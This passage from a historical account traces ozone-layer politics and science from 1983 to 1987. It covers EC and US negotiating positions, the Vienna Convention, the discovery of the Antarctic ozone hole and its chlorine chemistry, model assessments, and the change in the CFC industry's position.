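The Toronto Group's ban gives lower yearly output until 2011, and the EC's ceiling gives lower output after that. Total production since 1983 is smaller under the ban until about 2028, or until about 2013 if other uses kept growing by 4.5 per cent a year, as they had since 1976.

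Neither plan would have cut emissions by anything close to the roughly 75 to 83 per cent needed to stop CFCs from building up in the air. Aerosols made up only a third of sales in 1983, so even a complete ban would have fallen far short, and the EC plan allowed emissions to rise. The American delegate defended the options as giving time for research, with more action later if necessary. A treaty that combined a deep, early aerosol cut with a low ceiling on total output would have met both objections, and in 1980 UNEP's governing body had recommended cutting use and freezing capacity together. Option 3 and the EC plan both combined an aerosol cut with a cap on capacity, but a country could avoid option 3 by choosing another option, and the EC had already made the aerosol cut its plan required.

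### Why the EC resisted

The first reason was trade. EC exports of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by 24 per cent between 1976 and 1984, to 103 kilotonnes, a third of production. The cap protected this business because factories with spare capacity could supply growing markets abroad, while countries without factories could not build any. Canada warned that a worldwide cap could transfer a great deal of money from developing countries to producers in rich ones. The EC partly met this objection by adding an exemption for vital needs in developing countries.

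An aerosol ban would have hurt the EC much more than its rivals. Aerosols still accounted for 53 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold inside the EC in 1984. If 1976 is taken as the peak year, option 1 would have cut this use from 115 to 35 kilotonnes and removed a market for about a quarter of EC production. The United States had already taken its own loss and would have given up almost nothing more.

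Producers also helped to shape official negotiating positions, among them Britain's ICI and America's DuPont, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks in 1987. The British and French governments were the most reluctant in the EC to go beyond the 1980 measures.

Europeans had reason to question American motives. A treaty based on aerosol cuts would have imposed a cost on European firms that American firms had already paid, and the Commission complained that the four options were commercially unfair. DuPont had also spent some $70 million on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. Falkner reports that when the company backed international limits in 1986, many observers suspected it of trying to create a market for them. That motive is less plausible for 1985, since DuPont revived its substitutes programme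 only in 1986. The simpler commercial motive, wanting competitors to face the same rules, was plausible, but it does not make the American argument about the cap wrong.

The EC's procedures slowed any compromise. Ministers had based the 1980 decision on a treaty article that required unanimity, so a single government could block a stronger measure. The Commission also needed the ministers' permission to change its negotiating position. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council concerning the negotiations* (1985) gives an example. In October 1984 ministers had told the Commission to seek a clause letting the EC join the convention in its own right, without conditions. The United States wanted at least one member state to join as well, and the Soviet Union wanted a majority of them to join, so the Commission had to ask the ministers for new instructions on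 16 January 1985, five days before the next session.

These rules help to explain why the EC proposed its existing law as the model for a global agreement. Oberthür (1999), in *The EU as an International Actor*, calls the EC a laggard on ozone in the mid-1980s and finds that it led internationally more often on subjects where it already had legislation. A position that 10 governments had already accepted was easier to defend than a new one. The EC shifted towards stricter controls only in the talks of December 1986 to April 1987, and in 1989 it agreed to a complete phase-out.

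The common position also hid disagreement among member states. After the Munich conference, West Germany had asked the other members to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent by the start of 1981, and to cut further if new science pointed to greater danger. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979) records that request. The draft law that followed moved the deadline to the end of 1981. The Netherlands, which already required labels, put forward its own proposal alongside the EC's in October 1984. Historians usually count Denmark among the dissenters too, but UNEP's reports of the two sessions before Vienna mention no separate Danish proposal. The reports rarely name speakers, so this omission is weak evidence either way.

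### What governments agreed in Vienna

Delegates from 36 states met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told them that earlier environmental treaties had followed visible damage, while depletion of the ozone layer was "not yet upon us". In *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) urged governments not to treat the lack of measured ozone loss as a reason to keep producing CFCs. The Toronto Group and the European Community were no closer to agreement on limits, and the conference left limits out of the convention.

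UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) contains the full text that delegates adopted. Countries' main duty is to take "appropriate measures" against harm from activities that change, or are likely to change, the ozone layer. They must control such activities if these are found to have, or be likely to have, harmful effects. Governments therefore accepted in principle that a likely harm could justify action. But they tied the duty to each country's means and capabilities, and did not define which measures were appropriate.

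The more specific duties are to cooperate on research and monitoring, and to exchange scientific, technical, commercial and legal information, including figures on production, use and trade. These figures were badly needed because UNEP had tried and failed to obtain production data from countries outside the industry's reporting system. Countries must also cooperate on technology, with particular attention to the needs of developing countries.

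The convention sets no limit on any chemical, so a government could ratify it without closing a factory or changing a product. It mentions CFCs only in an annex, which lists them with methane, carbon dioxide, water and other substances thought capable of changing the ozone layer. The convention also has no compulsory way to settle disputes, which sixteen delegations, including those of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada, formally regretted. If negotiation fails and the countries involved have not agreed on a court or arbitrator, a commission can make recommendations, which they must consider in good faith.

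The convention did set up regular meetings of the parties, which could review the science and adopt protocols. If the parties could not reach consensus on changing a protocol, a two-thirds majority of its parties could adopt the change, though it would bind only those that accepted it. The convention could take effect only after 20 ratifications, and did so on 22 September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

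A separate resolution, also adopted on 22 March 1985, allowed talks on a protocol to continue before then. In it, governments asked UNEP to convene a new working group on a protocol to control the production, emissions and use of CFCs worldwide. They wanted the protocol to cover "both short and long term strategies", which left room for the Toronto Group's early cuts and the EC's limit on growth. They also called for a workshop on costs and future demand, and told negotiators to take account of the scientific assessments due over the following year. They urged all states to control CFC emissions as far as practicable until a protocol took effect.

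The resolution was not binding, and some governments wanted even less. Japan declared that even the decision to keep working on a protocol should wait for the next scientific assessment, and that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions. Spain stated for the record that the call for interim controls was addressed only to individual countries. The EC, however, supported the resolution and signed the convention the same day, along with seven of its member states.

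Governments also authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". They chose that date when the forecast of ozone loss was far below its 1979 level and ground stations had found no decline. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May, less than two months later.

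## 1985–1986: the Antarctic ozone hole, which no model had predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured column ozone with a Dobson instrument at Halley Bay, a research station at 76° south, since 1956. The full records went home by ship and usually arrived more than a year later. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the records in Cambridge, was the first to plot the lowest spring values from all the years on one graph, which showed a fall since the late 1970s. At first he thought the fall was "peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest", according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

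In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported a fall in spring ozone over Britain's Halley station. October ozone there had stayed fairly steady for about 20 years. In 1983 it dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time, and by 1984 the ozone layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Summer values had hardly changed. A second British station, further north at 65° south, had recorded a smaller spring decline.

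Farman and colleagues reported a loss of ozone and also criticised the forecasts. Recent assessments had used single-column models for 30° north to conclude that total ozone would change little for at least a decade, and people often accepted such results by default as estimates for the whole globe. The new measurements came from Antarctica, which those models did not represent.

They suspected chlorine. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they thought it unlikely that winds had carried the ozone away. They suggested that the extreme cold from midwinter into spring made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to extra chlorine, which would alter the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They also plotted the growth of CFCs beside the fall in ozone. The match was suggestive, but so would be a match with anything else that rose steadily over those years.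 The southern oceans, for example, warmed as October ozone at Halley fell. NOAA's *Science Introduction*, an extract from the plan for a 1987 research mission, gives the correlation as −0.74 over 1957–1985.

### What the satellite had recorded

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives NASA's own account, which differs from the popular story. In that story, a NASA program deleted very low ozone readings as errors, and NASA found them only after the British paper appeared.

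NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments since October 1978. A program estimated the amount of ozone by comparing the ultraviolet light they recorded with 21 standard profiles, or typical distributions of ozone by height, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units. The program could not reliably process readings far below that range, so it flagged them but did not delete them. Processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not process the October 1983 data until June 1984.

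The team then noticed the low values and suspected a fault, because the satellite was well past its one-year design life. They ruled that out and checked the published readings from the American station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units, roughly double the satellite's. The South Pole figures were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Good readings from October 1984 matched the satellite's. In December the team submitted a conference abstract on the low values, five months before the British paper came out.

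The abstract disproves the main part of the popular story, though the story is right that the program could not handle ozone values lower than anyone expected. In an interview quoted by readers of RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, Farman agreed that NASA had not deleted the October data. He remained unimpressed, saying that the program had flagged something like 70 per cent of it and nobody was looking.

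Poor communication caused more of the delay than the software did. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA balloon centre asking whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units, but the centre did not handle satellite data. The British had not sent Halley's readings to the world ozone archive, where NASA looked for comparisons. Shigeru Chubachi had measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and reported it at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed.

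NASA's scientists showed their first satellite map of the hole in Prague in August 1985. It confirmed the British result and showed that the loss covered the whole continent. Sherwood Rowland then passed a map to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. The table gives October averages from the same satellite, published in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues.

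| Latitude | 1979 | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | Change, 1979–1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80° south | 319 | 224 | 192 | 212 | −40% |
| 70° south | 378 | 300 | 258 | 288 | −32% |
| 60° south | 421 | 380 | 329 | 358 | −22% |
| 50° south | 401 | 376 | 343 | 370 | −14% |
| 40° south | 367 | 350 | 329 | 348 | −10% |

Instrument drift could account for 10 to 15 units of any change, which is most of the fall at 40° south by 1986 but little of the fall near the pole. Ozone in 1979, the table's first year, was close to its level in the early 1970s, so the choice of starting year does not exaggerate the loss. Between 70° and 80° south, the October average was 333 units in 1979, and an earlier satellite had measured 334 in 1971 and 337 in 1972.

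### Why the models missed it

The forecasts put most of the destruction at an altitude of around 40 kilometres and implied that the global ozone column would thin by only about 1 per cent a decade. The Antarctic loss occurred between about 12 and 24 kilometres. The models included only gas-phase reactions, which left nearly all the chlorine at that height in its two reservoirs, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

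Freed chlorine alone could not explain the loss, because the cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 needs a free oxygen atom for its second step, and the low Sun of the Antarctic spring produces very few of them at that height. A chemical explanation therefore had to show how chlorine left its reservoirs and how it could keep destroying ozone without free oxygen atoms. It also had to explain why the loss was so sudden. Chlorine had probably doubled in about 15 years, but most of the ozone loss had come since 1979.

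### Chlorine, rising air or the Sun

By 1986 scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation, and only one of them gave governments a reason to cut CFCs.

In the chlorine theories, reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds released chlorine from reservoir compounds. Other scientists thought the ozone had moved rather than been destroyed. Air normally sinks over Antarctica and brings ozone down with it. Jerry Mahlman and a colleague proposed that weaker atmospheric waves were carrying less heat and ozone to the pole in winter. When the Sun returned, it would warm this unusually cold air and make it rise, drawing in ozone-poor air from below. A rise of about 5 kilometres during September would have been enough to cause the observed fall in ozone. Ka Kit Tung's group also proposed rising air, but thought volcanic particles might be heating it.

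Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan of NASA suggested that the peak of solar activity in 1979 had created nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank over the pole and destroyed ozone. If so, the hole would fade by itself and return with a later solar peak. Shanklin has since said that Halley's record should have ruled this out at once, because it covered more than one solar cycle.

Measurements of three gases could distinguish between the theories. One of the gases was nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground and becomes scarcer with height, so rising air would bring more of it into the ozone layer.

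| Explanation | Nitrogen dioxide in the hole | Chlorine monoxide | Nitrous oxide | Would cutting CFCs help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine released on clouds | Very low | Very high | Not raised | Yes |
| Rising air | No special change | No special change | Raised | No |
| Solar-cycle nitrogen | High | No special change | Not raised | No |

As evidence for the theory of rising air, Tung pointed out that temperatures had dropped wherever ozone had. But ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so its loss could have caused the cooling. Ozone had also declined well outside the region where polar clouds form, as the table of satellite averages shows, and Mark Schoeberl of NASA asked how chemistry on those clouds could account for that. Rowland replied that the stratosphere contains fine droplets of sulphuric acid at all latitudes, and that similar reactions might take place on them.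 Ozone-poor air could also spread north after the polar winds broke up each spring.

### How the clouds free chlorine

Susan Solomon of NOAA and her co-authors, including Garcia and Rowland, proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) that the two chlorine reservoirs react with each other on cloud particles. Other groups added steps over the following year, and the full sequence is as follows.

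1. During the polar night, the polar vortex cuts off the air over Antarctica. Below about −80°C, water and nitric acid freeze into thin clouds in the lower stratosphere.
2. On the cloud particles, the reservoirs react: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. This reaction is slow between gases. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice.
3. When the Sun returns, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. These attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide (ClO).
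4. Chlorine monoxide would normally combine with nitrogen dioxide and turn back into chlorine nitrate. The clouds have taken up most of the nitrogen, however, and the largest particles carry it down out of the layer, so the chlorine stays active.
5. Chlorine monoxide reacts with HO₂, with bromine monoxide or with another molecule of itself, and the chlorine atoms become free again. None of these cycles needs a free oxygen atom. Each turns two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen.
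6. Later in spring the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the vortex breaks up. Air from outside brings in ozone, along with nitrogen oxides that tie up the chlorine.

The mechanism explains the place, season and height of the loss. Steven Wofsy's group later suggested how it could also explain why the loss began so suddenly. For each molecule of hydrogen chloride that reacts on the clouds, the chlorine released can tie up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide. If the air starts with 10 units of nitrogen oxides and 4 of hydrogen chloride, there is enough nitrogen dioxide to turn all the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. With 6 units of hydrogen chloride, the nitrogen dioxide runs out first and active chlorine builds up. A slow rise in chlorine could therefore have had little effect for decades and then crossed a threshold in the late 1970s. Hartmann and colleagues called this explanation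 qualitative, since nobody had yet modelled the 20-year record quantitatively.

In 1986 nobody had measured the reaction on ice that the proposal depended on. Earlier experiments on related surfaces suggested that at most about one collision in a thousand would lead to a reaction. Laboratory experiments published in 1987 found that at least one collision in 20 did so when chlorine nitrate hit ice containing hydrogen chloride.

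### The expedition to McMurdo

According to *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986*, eighteen scientists from four institutions worked at McMurdo, an American station at 78° south, between August and November 1986. Susan Solomon led them. American government agencies and the industry's Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for the expedition. The team identified gases overhead from the light and radio waves those gases absorb or emit, and sent up 33 balloons to measure ozone at different heights.

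The results ruled out the solar theory of the hole, which required abundant nitrogen oxides and the greatest ozone loss high in the stratosphere. Solomon's team measured less nitrogen dioxide than they had observed anywhere else in the world, and the balloon measurements showed the loss at altitudes between about 12 and 20 kilometres.

The chlorine measurements matched what the cloud theory required. A group from Stony Brook estimated chlorine monoxide at between 0.5 and 2 parts per billion, compared with a typical 0.01 at similar heights over North America. The atmosphere's total chlorine was only about 3 parts per billion, so between a sixth and two-thirds of it was in this active form. Solomon's own group detected chlorine dioxide, which forms when chlorine monoxide meets bromine monoxide and had never been found in the atmosphere before. A third group found very little hydrogen chloride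 in mid-September but nearly three times as much by 8 October, which fits with chlorine returning to its reservoirs as spring advanced.

While still at McMurdo, the team told reporters that it had strong evidence against two of the theories and suspected that a chemical process was "fundamentally responsible", according to *Scientists seek cause of ozone hole* (1986) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The team was too confident about its evidence against the rising-air theory. Zurer (1987) reported in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* that supporters of the rival theories were still shouting at each other the following June.

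The expedition's two pieces of evidence on air motion were both open to challenge. Balloon instruments showed fine particles sinking, which suggested that the air was sinking too, but Mahlman objected that such particles fall through the air around them. The Stony Brook group first reported surprisingly little nitrous oxide, which would have counted against rising air, and then revised the figure upwards. Some critics began to doubt the group's chlorine monoxide figures as well. One station could also show only so much, because its instruments were, as the modeller Dak Sze noted, "in one place looking up". Only the flights into the hole in August and September 1987 settled the matter.

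### A fast loss and an incomplete model

Whatever its cause, the hole weakened the industry's case for waiting. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had counted on ground stations to give early warning of a slow loss, but about a third of the October ozone over Halley had disappeared before anyone published the loss. The instruments had worked, but people had been slow to pass on the data and had distrusted the low readings.

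A global average would have been a poor way to detect the Antarctic loss in any case. The area south of 70°S is about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so losing 40 per cent of the ozone there lowers the world average by roughly 1 per cent. If the loss lasts two months, the yearly average falls by only about 0.2 per cent. The association could still say, correctly, that the Antarctic data did not meet its test for a global decline.

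The hole's implications for the forecasts were harder to determine. The models that governments relied on had left out a process that could remove a large share of the ozone over a continent, but that did not mean their forecasts of ozone loss for the rest of the world were too low. The cloud reactions need extreme cold, and the air in the Arctic vortex is on average nearly 10°C warmer than in the Antarctic one. Reactions on sulphuric acid droplets might matter in warmer regions, but nobody could yet say how much ozone they would destroy.

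Scientists therefore had no better number to give the negotiators. Daniel Albritton, a NOAA scientist, later explained that they did not cite the hole as a reason for the Protocol, because they had not agreed on its cause. They presented forecasts for the global ozone layer instead.

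## 1985–April 1987: scientific assessments, model comparisons and the change in industry's position

Scientists took the global forecasts they gave negotiators mainly from WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Until then governments had drawn on separate reviews, so delegates could argue from different numbers. The American National Academy had published a series of reports, Britain's environment department had issued a report in 1979, and the European Commission had sponsored a short summary in 1981.

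### One assessment for all governments

About 150 scientists from 11 countries wrote the new three-volume assessment. NASA coordinated the work and sponsored it jointly with WMO, UNEP, the European Commission, West Germany's research ministry and two other American agencies. The Commission was the Americans' main opponent in the treaty talks, so its sponsorship made the results harder to dismiss as American science. However, Brazil was the only developing country among the 11, and no Soviet scientists took part.

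*Introduction and Science Summary*, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, describes how the work was organised. Small groups drafted the chapters at more than 30 meetings between November 1984 and May 1985. In July the chapter leaders spent a week in Switzerland going through the drafts with senior reviewers and the sponsors, and the revised text went to the printers at the end of the year.

Predicted ozone loss had risen again. Assuming CFC releases stayed at the 1980 rate, single-column models predicted a steady-state loss of about 5 to 8 per cent, and two-dimensional models predicted about 9 per cent on average, with 4 per cent in the tropics and 14 per cent near the poles.

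Forecasts with dates were more useful to negotiators. The modellers assumed that carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide would keep rising, and varied only the growth of CFC emissions. When emissions grew by 1.5 per cent a year or less, the modelled ozone column thinned by under 3 per cent in 70 years. When they grew by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies emissions nearly eightfold over that time, it thinned by 10 per cent and was still thinning rapidly. On these figures, the main danger was continued growth in CFC use.

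Cox and colleagues reported the results of different kinds of model side by side, without trying to settle every disagreement, and listed where the models failed to match the real atmosphere. One disagreement was over whether ozone loss would accelerate once chlorine passed a threshold, as both sides had argued in 1984. Single-column models still showed strong acceleration, but in two-dimensional models the loss rose almost in proportion to chlorine.

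They also tested how much the forecast depended on uncertain reaction rates, using a Monte Carlo calculation, which runs the model many times with rates picked at random from their likely ranges. For constant CFC releases, the result was a loss of 5.7 per cent, plus or minus 5.4 percentage points, with a long tail towards larger losses. Uncertainty about the rates of known reactions therefore gave a range from almost no loss to more than 11 per cent. The method cannot account for reactions missing from the model. Cox and colleagues recognised that reactions on particles mattered in the lower atmosphere, but not yet that they mattered in the stratosphere. Their summary mentions the Antarctic loss only briefly, as a subject for further analysis.

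### Leesburg: comparing the rival plans

In Vienna, governments had requested a workshop, which UNEP held in two parts, the first in Rome in May 1986 and the second in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Experts from 26 countries attended the second part. Benedick, who chaired it, told them they were there to exchange views and not to negotiate, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986).

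Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research group, compared the rival treaty plans by how much chlorine they would eventually put into the stratosphere. With no controls and CFC production growing by 1 per cent a year, emissions up to 2075 would commit the atmosphere to 14 parts per billion of chlorine. Bans on particular uses would reduce this little or not at all, to between 12 and 14 parts, because manufacturers could sell the same CFCs for other purposes. Capping production at existing capacity would lead to about 11 parts, and limiting it to 1984 levels would lead to 7. Mintzer concluded that neither the Toronto Group's aerosol ban nor the EC's cap was adequate.

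Other speakers used similar models and reached very different conclusions about policy. John Hoffman of EPA calculated that emissions would have to fall below their 1980 level to keep ozone loss at 50° north under 2 per cent. The chemical industry's research panel calculated that doubling emissions would thin the ozone column by only 3.5 per cent. These results were compatible because Hoffman was looking at a latitude where the predicted loss was above average. He had also chosen a stricter limit, and the models could not determine how much loss people should accept.

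James Hammitt of the RAND Corporation, another American research institute, compared the cost of regulating at once with the cost of waiting five to ten years for better science and then, if necessary, making deeper cuts to reach the same total emissions. Suppose early controls cost $1 billion and would save $2.5 billion in later costs if cuts proved necessary. Acting early is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing cuts is above 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 per cent. Hammitt estimated the break-even chance at between about 30 and 50 per cent. A government that doubted CFCs were a serious threat could therefore still expect to save money by acting early.

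Robert Watson of NASA closed the scientific discussion with two points that simplified the negotiators' task. He said that ozone responds to the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so it makes no difference whether a CFC came from a spray can or a refrigerator. He also advised delegates not to let the Antarctic hole influence their approach to a protocol, because scientists needed a year or two to study it, after which governments could re-examine their policies.

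The workshop also provided missing data on Soviet CFC production. Cox and colleagues had found that CFC-12 was building up faster than the industry's figures could explain, and they had too little information about Soviet and East European releases. At Leesburg, the Soviet expert disclosed that the Soviet Union could produce about 60,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year.

### Würzburg: nine ways to control CFCs

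In February 1987 the American delegation gave negotiators forecasts from a single simplified model, which the other delegations could not check. A British minister told Parliament in March that Britain was developing a model at Cambridge so that its environment department could make independent assessments (Hansard, 1987). UNEP responded to the problem by inviting seven experts from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Their report is *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1987).

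EPA drew up nine scenarios from the draft treaty. The last column of this table shows the projected emissions for 2050 divided by those for 1985.

| Case | Controls | Compliance by developed countries | World emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 2050 (1985 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developed countries freeze CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1986 levels | 80% | 3.1 |
| 2 | As case 1, with faster growth in methane | 80% | 3.1 |
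| 3 | As case 1 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 4 | As case 1, but the freeze also covers CFC-113 | 80% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 25% cut in CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 6 | 50% cut in those three CFCs and two halons | 80% | 2.7 |
| 7 | As case 6, with faster growth in methane | 80% | 2.7 |
| 8 | As case 6 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 9 | Every country freezes all eight ozone-depleting chemicals in the study at 1990 levels | Complete | about 1.2 |

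Most of these scenarios were much weaker than they sound. EPA assumed that CFC use in developing countries would grow rapidly, and that even developing countries that accepted a limit could reach 2.5 times the world average use per person at the time. World emissions could therefore double even if every developed country halved its use.

In case 1, the models predicted that the world would lose between 6.1 and 10.2 per cent of its ozone by 2050. In case 9, a true global freeze, they predicted a loss of less than 2 per cent. That figure covers only the loss up to 2050, however, and under a freeze CFCs would keep building up for decades afterwards.

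The experts also concluded that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would let chlorine continue to rise significantly. EPA expected that if nobody controlled CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, its emissions would rise from about 130,000 tonnes in 1985 to 830,000 in 2050.

At the treaty talks in Geneva later that month, a scientific group compared the chemicals by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is how much ozone a kilogram of a substance destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) gives the production and ODP figures below. Multiplying production by ODP shows each chemical's share of the predicted damage.

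| Chemical | World production in 1985 (thousand tonnes) | ODP | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 340 | 1.0 | 31% |
| CFC-12 | 440 | 1.0 | 40% |
| CFC-113 | 160 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Halon-1301 | about 10 | 10 | 9% |
| Halon-1211 | about 10 | 3 | 3% |
| Methyl chloroform | 550 | 0.1 | 5% |
| CFC-22 | 210 | 0.05 | 1% |

Halons made up about 1 per cent of the tonnage and 12 per cent of the damage, although their ODP values were provisional. A treaty that covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have left out the sources of almost a third of the damage, including some of the fastest-growing ones.

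### Why agreement between models was not proof

Tolba told the Geneva meeting that Würzburg had confirmed a scientific consensus, and that nobody could now oppose controls on the ground that scientists disagreed. He said that each modeller had run all nine scenarios, with very similar results. In fact the experts compared five models on only four of the scenarios, and a simplified version of one American model ran all nine. The five included both this simplified version and the original model. Their estimates of ozone loss agreed to within a factor of two.

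The experts themselves were more careful than Tolba. The models still shared much of their chemistry, as they had in 1984, and the experts warned that a new discovery could move all the forecasts together, in either direction. A model's forecast can be written as:

forecast = true value + shared error + the model's own error

Subtracting one model's forecast from another's cancels both the true value and the error the models share. The spread between models therefore measures only their individual errors, and adding more models of the same kind does not reduce the shared error.

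There was already evidence that the models shared errors. They still calculated too little ozone above 35 kilometres and lacked the polar-cloud reactions, which the Würzburg report does not mention. The experts did acknowledge that unexpected changes could occur, and suggested that the protocol might need a way to respond quickly.

Models that disagreed about the size of the loss agreed that stricter and broader controls would reduce it, so the comparison was better evidence for choosing between policies than for predicting the loss. The experts called the choice of scenario the largest single uncertainty in their results. In Geneva, European CFC producers disputed EPA's growth rates and its estimate of how much developing countries already used. EPA's representative thought the growth rates were probably too low. UNEP's addendum to the Würzburg report gives results for six simpler scenarios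 that the experts had requested, and these confirmed that the developing countries' starting share made a large difference. Japan complained that UNEP had not invited it to Würzburg.

### What American officials read in May 1987

A background paper for the 20 May 1987 meeting of the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of President Reagan's cabinet, shows how much the US government was told about this uncertainty. It is in the Reagan Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

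Officials read in the paper that the models agreed with one another within acceptable limits, but that measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the modelled amount by as much as 30 to 50 per cent. The paper did not explain how the models could agree and still be wrong.

The evidence on ozone trends conflicted. Ground-based Dobson instruments showed no change in global ozone, while satellite data and a smaller set of ground stations showed a significant decline, mostly since 1981. That decline might have come from a drifting satellite sensor, the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, the El Niño of that year, changes in the Sun, or CFCs. Interpretations ranged from no obvious human effect to a decline two or three times larger than theory predicted. A full re-evaluation was due in late autumn, after the date already set for signing the protocol.

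The paper accurately stated that the cause of the Antarctic hole had not been established, and that the observations were consistent with the chlorine theory but did not prove it. It was less accurate in stating that an increase in ozone in a ring around Antarctica roughly offset the loss above the continent. NASA's satellite averages had shown October ozone falling as far north as 40° south, so officials received a more reassuring account on this point than the data supported.

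### Why American producers accepted limits

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of American companies that made or used CFCs, announced its support for a global limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont also backed international limits. This was a large change from the industry's earlier opposition, but a limit on growth did not require any company to cut output.

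The industry said it changed its position because of the science. Kevin Fay, who represented the coalition under its later name, told Congress in 1995 that in 1980 companies had expected rigorous research to disprove the theory. He said that after taking part in the international assessment, they concluded that continued growth in CFCs could create serious and unacceptable risks. The American Institute of Physics reported his testimony in *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). Fay was speaking nine years after the change, when companies were about to stop making CFCs, but his explanation fits the assessment, which had predicted small ozone losses if CFCs grew slowly and large ones if they grew fast. It also fits the limited measure that the companies accepted.

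The suspicion that DuPont wanted to create a market for substitutes had some logic. The company estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless regulation made CFCs scarce. At Leesburg, David Wirth and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental campaign group, openly encouraged this reasoning, arguing that the companies leading the search for alternatives might gain from supporting a phase-out.

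But DuPont had no substitute ready to sell. The White House paper estimated that substitutes were five to ten years away, probably closer to ten. Known manufacturing processes gave low yields and produced waste, some of it toxic. Companies would probably settle on a process before starting toxicity tests, which would take three to four years. They would then have to build factories while customers tested and redesigned their products. DuPont estimated five to six years, not counting the time customers needed to switch. A leading candidate, now known as HFC-134a, contains no chlorine and has an ODP of zero, but nobody was making it commercially in 1985.

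CFCs made up a very small part of the cost of most finished products, so the higher price of substitutes was less of an obstacle than it seems. Producers mainly needed to know that a market would exist before they invested. EPA doubted that a freeze would create one. It reasoned that users could save CFCs cheaply in other ways, which would keep CFC prices too low for substitutes to compete unless governments cut use by half or more. If EPA was right, the growth limit that the industry accepted in 1986 would have done little to help DuPont sell substitutes.

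The threat of regulation at home is a more convincing commercial explanation. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued EPA, and a court order required the agency to issue a proposed decision by 1 December 1987 on whether to regulate CFCs further. American law set a low threshold for action, and the government's treaty policy explicitly aimed to avoid the disadvantage of rules that applied only in the United States. A company that took the new science seriously and expected regulation at home had two good reasons to want its European competitors to face the same limits.

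## December 1986–April 1987: the talks that produced the Chairman's text

Three months after American producers accepted a limit on growth, governments returned to the protocol they had put off in 1985. Their new working group, the Vienna Group, met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 1986, in Vienna from 23 to 27 February 1987, and in Geneva from 27 to 30 April. Winfried Lang of Austria chaired it. UNEP had expected 55 governments at the first session, but only 25 came, and China and India were absent, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986).

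UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records what each side wanted in December. The best sources for the positions at the end of April are UNEP's report on the third session and the Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, which Benedick drafted in May 1987.

| Bloc | Opening position, December 1986 | Position at the end of April 1987 |
|---|---|---|
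| United States | Freeze near current levels, then scheduled cuts of up to 95% | Same aims; willing to negotiate on the Chairman's text, but not committed to its figures |
| Canada and the Nordic states | Canada: a world limit on emissions, divided among countries. Nordics: early cuts, with controls based on emissions | Accept a 20% cut, want a further 30% to be automatic, and think the text may be too weak |
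| EC | Limit production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, then review | Freeze, then an automatic 20% cut; any further cut only if a majority votes for it |
| Japan | Regulation if needed, on terms fair enough for all to accept | Informally accepts the 20% cut; wants a vote before any further cut |
| Soviet Union | National quotas; full exemption for developing countries | Wants a modest start; does not oppose the 20% cut |
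| Developing countries (mainly Argentina and Egypt) | Main producers and users should pay; poorer countries need help and room to grow | Informally accept the 20% cut; a draft article would exempt low-consuming countries for 5 or 10 years |

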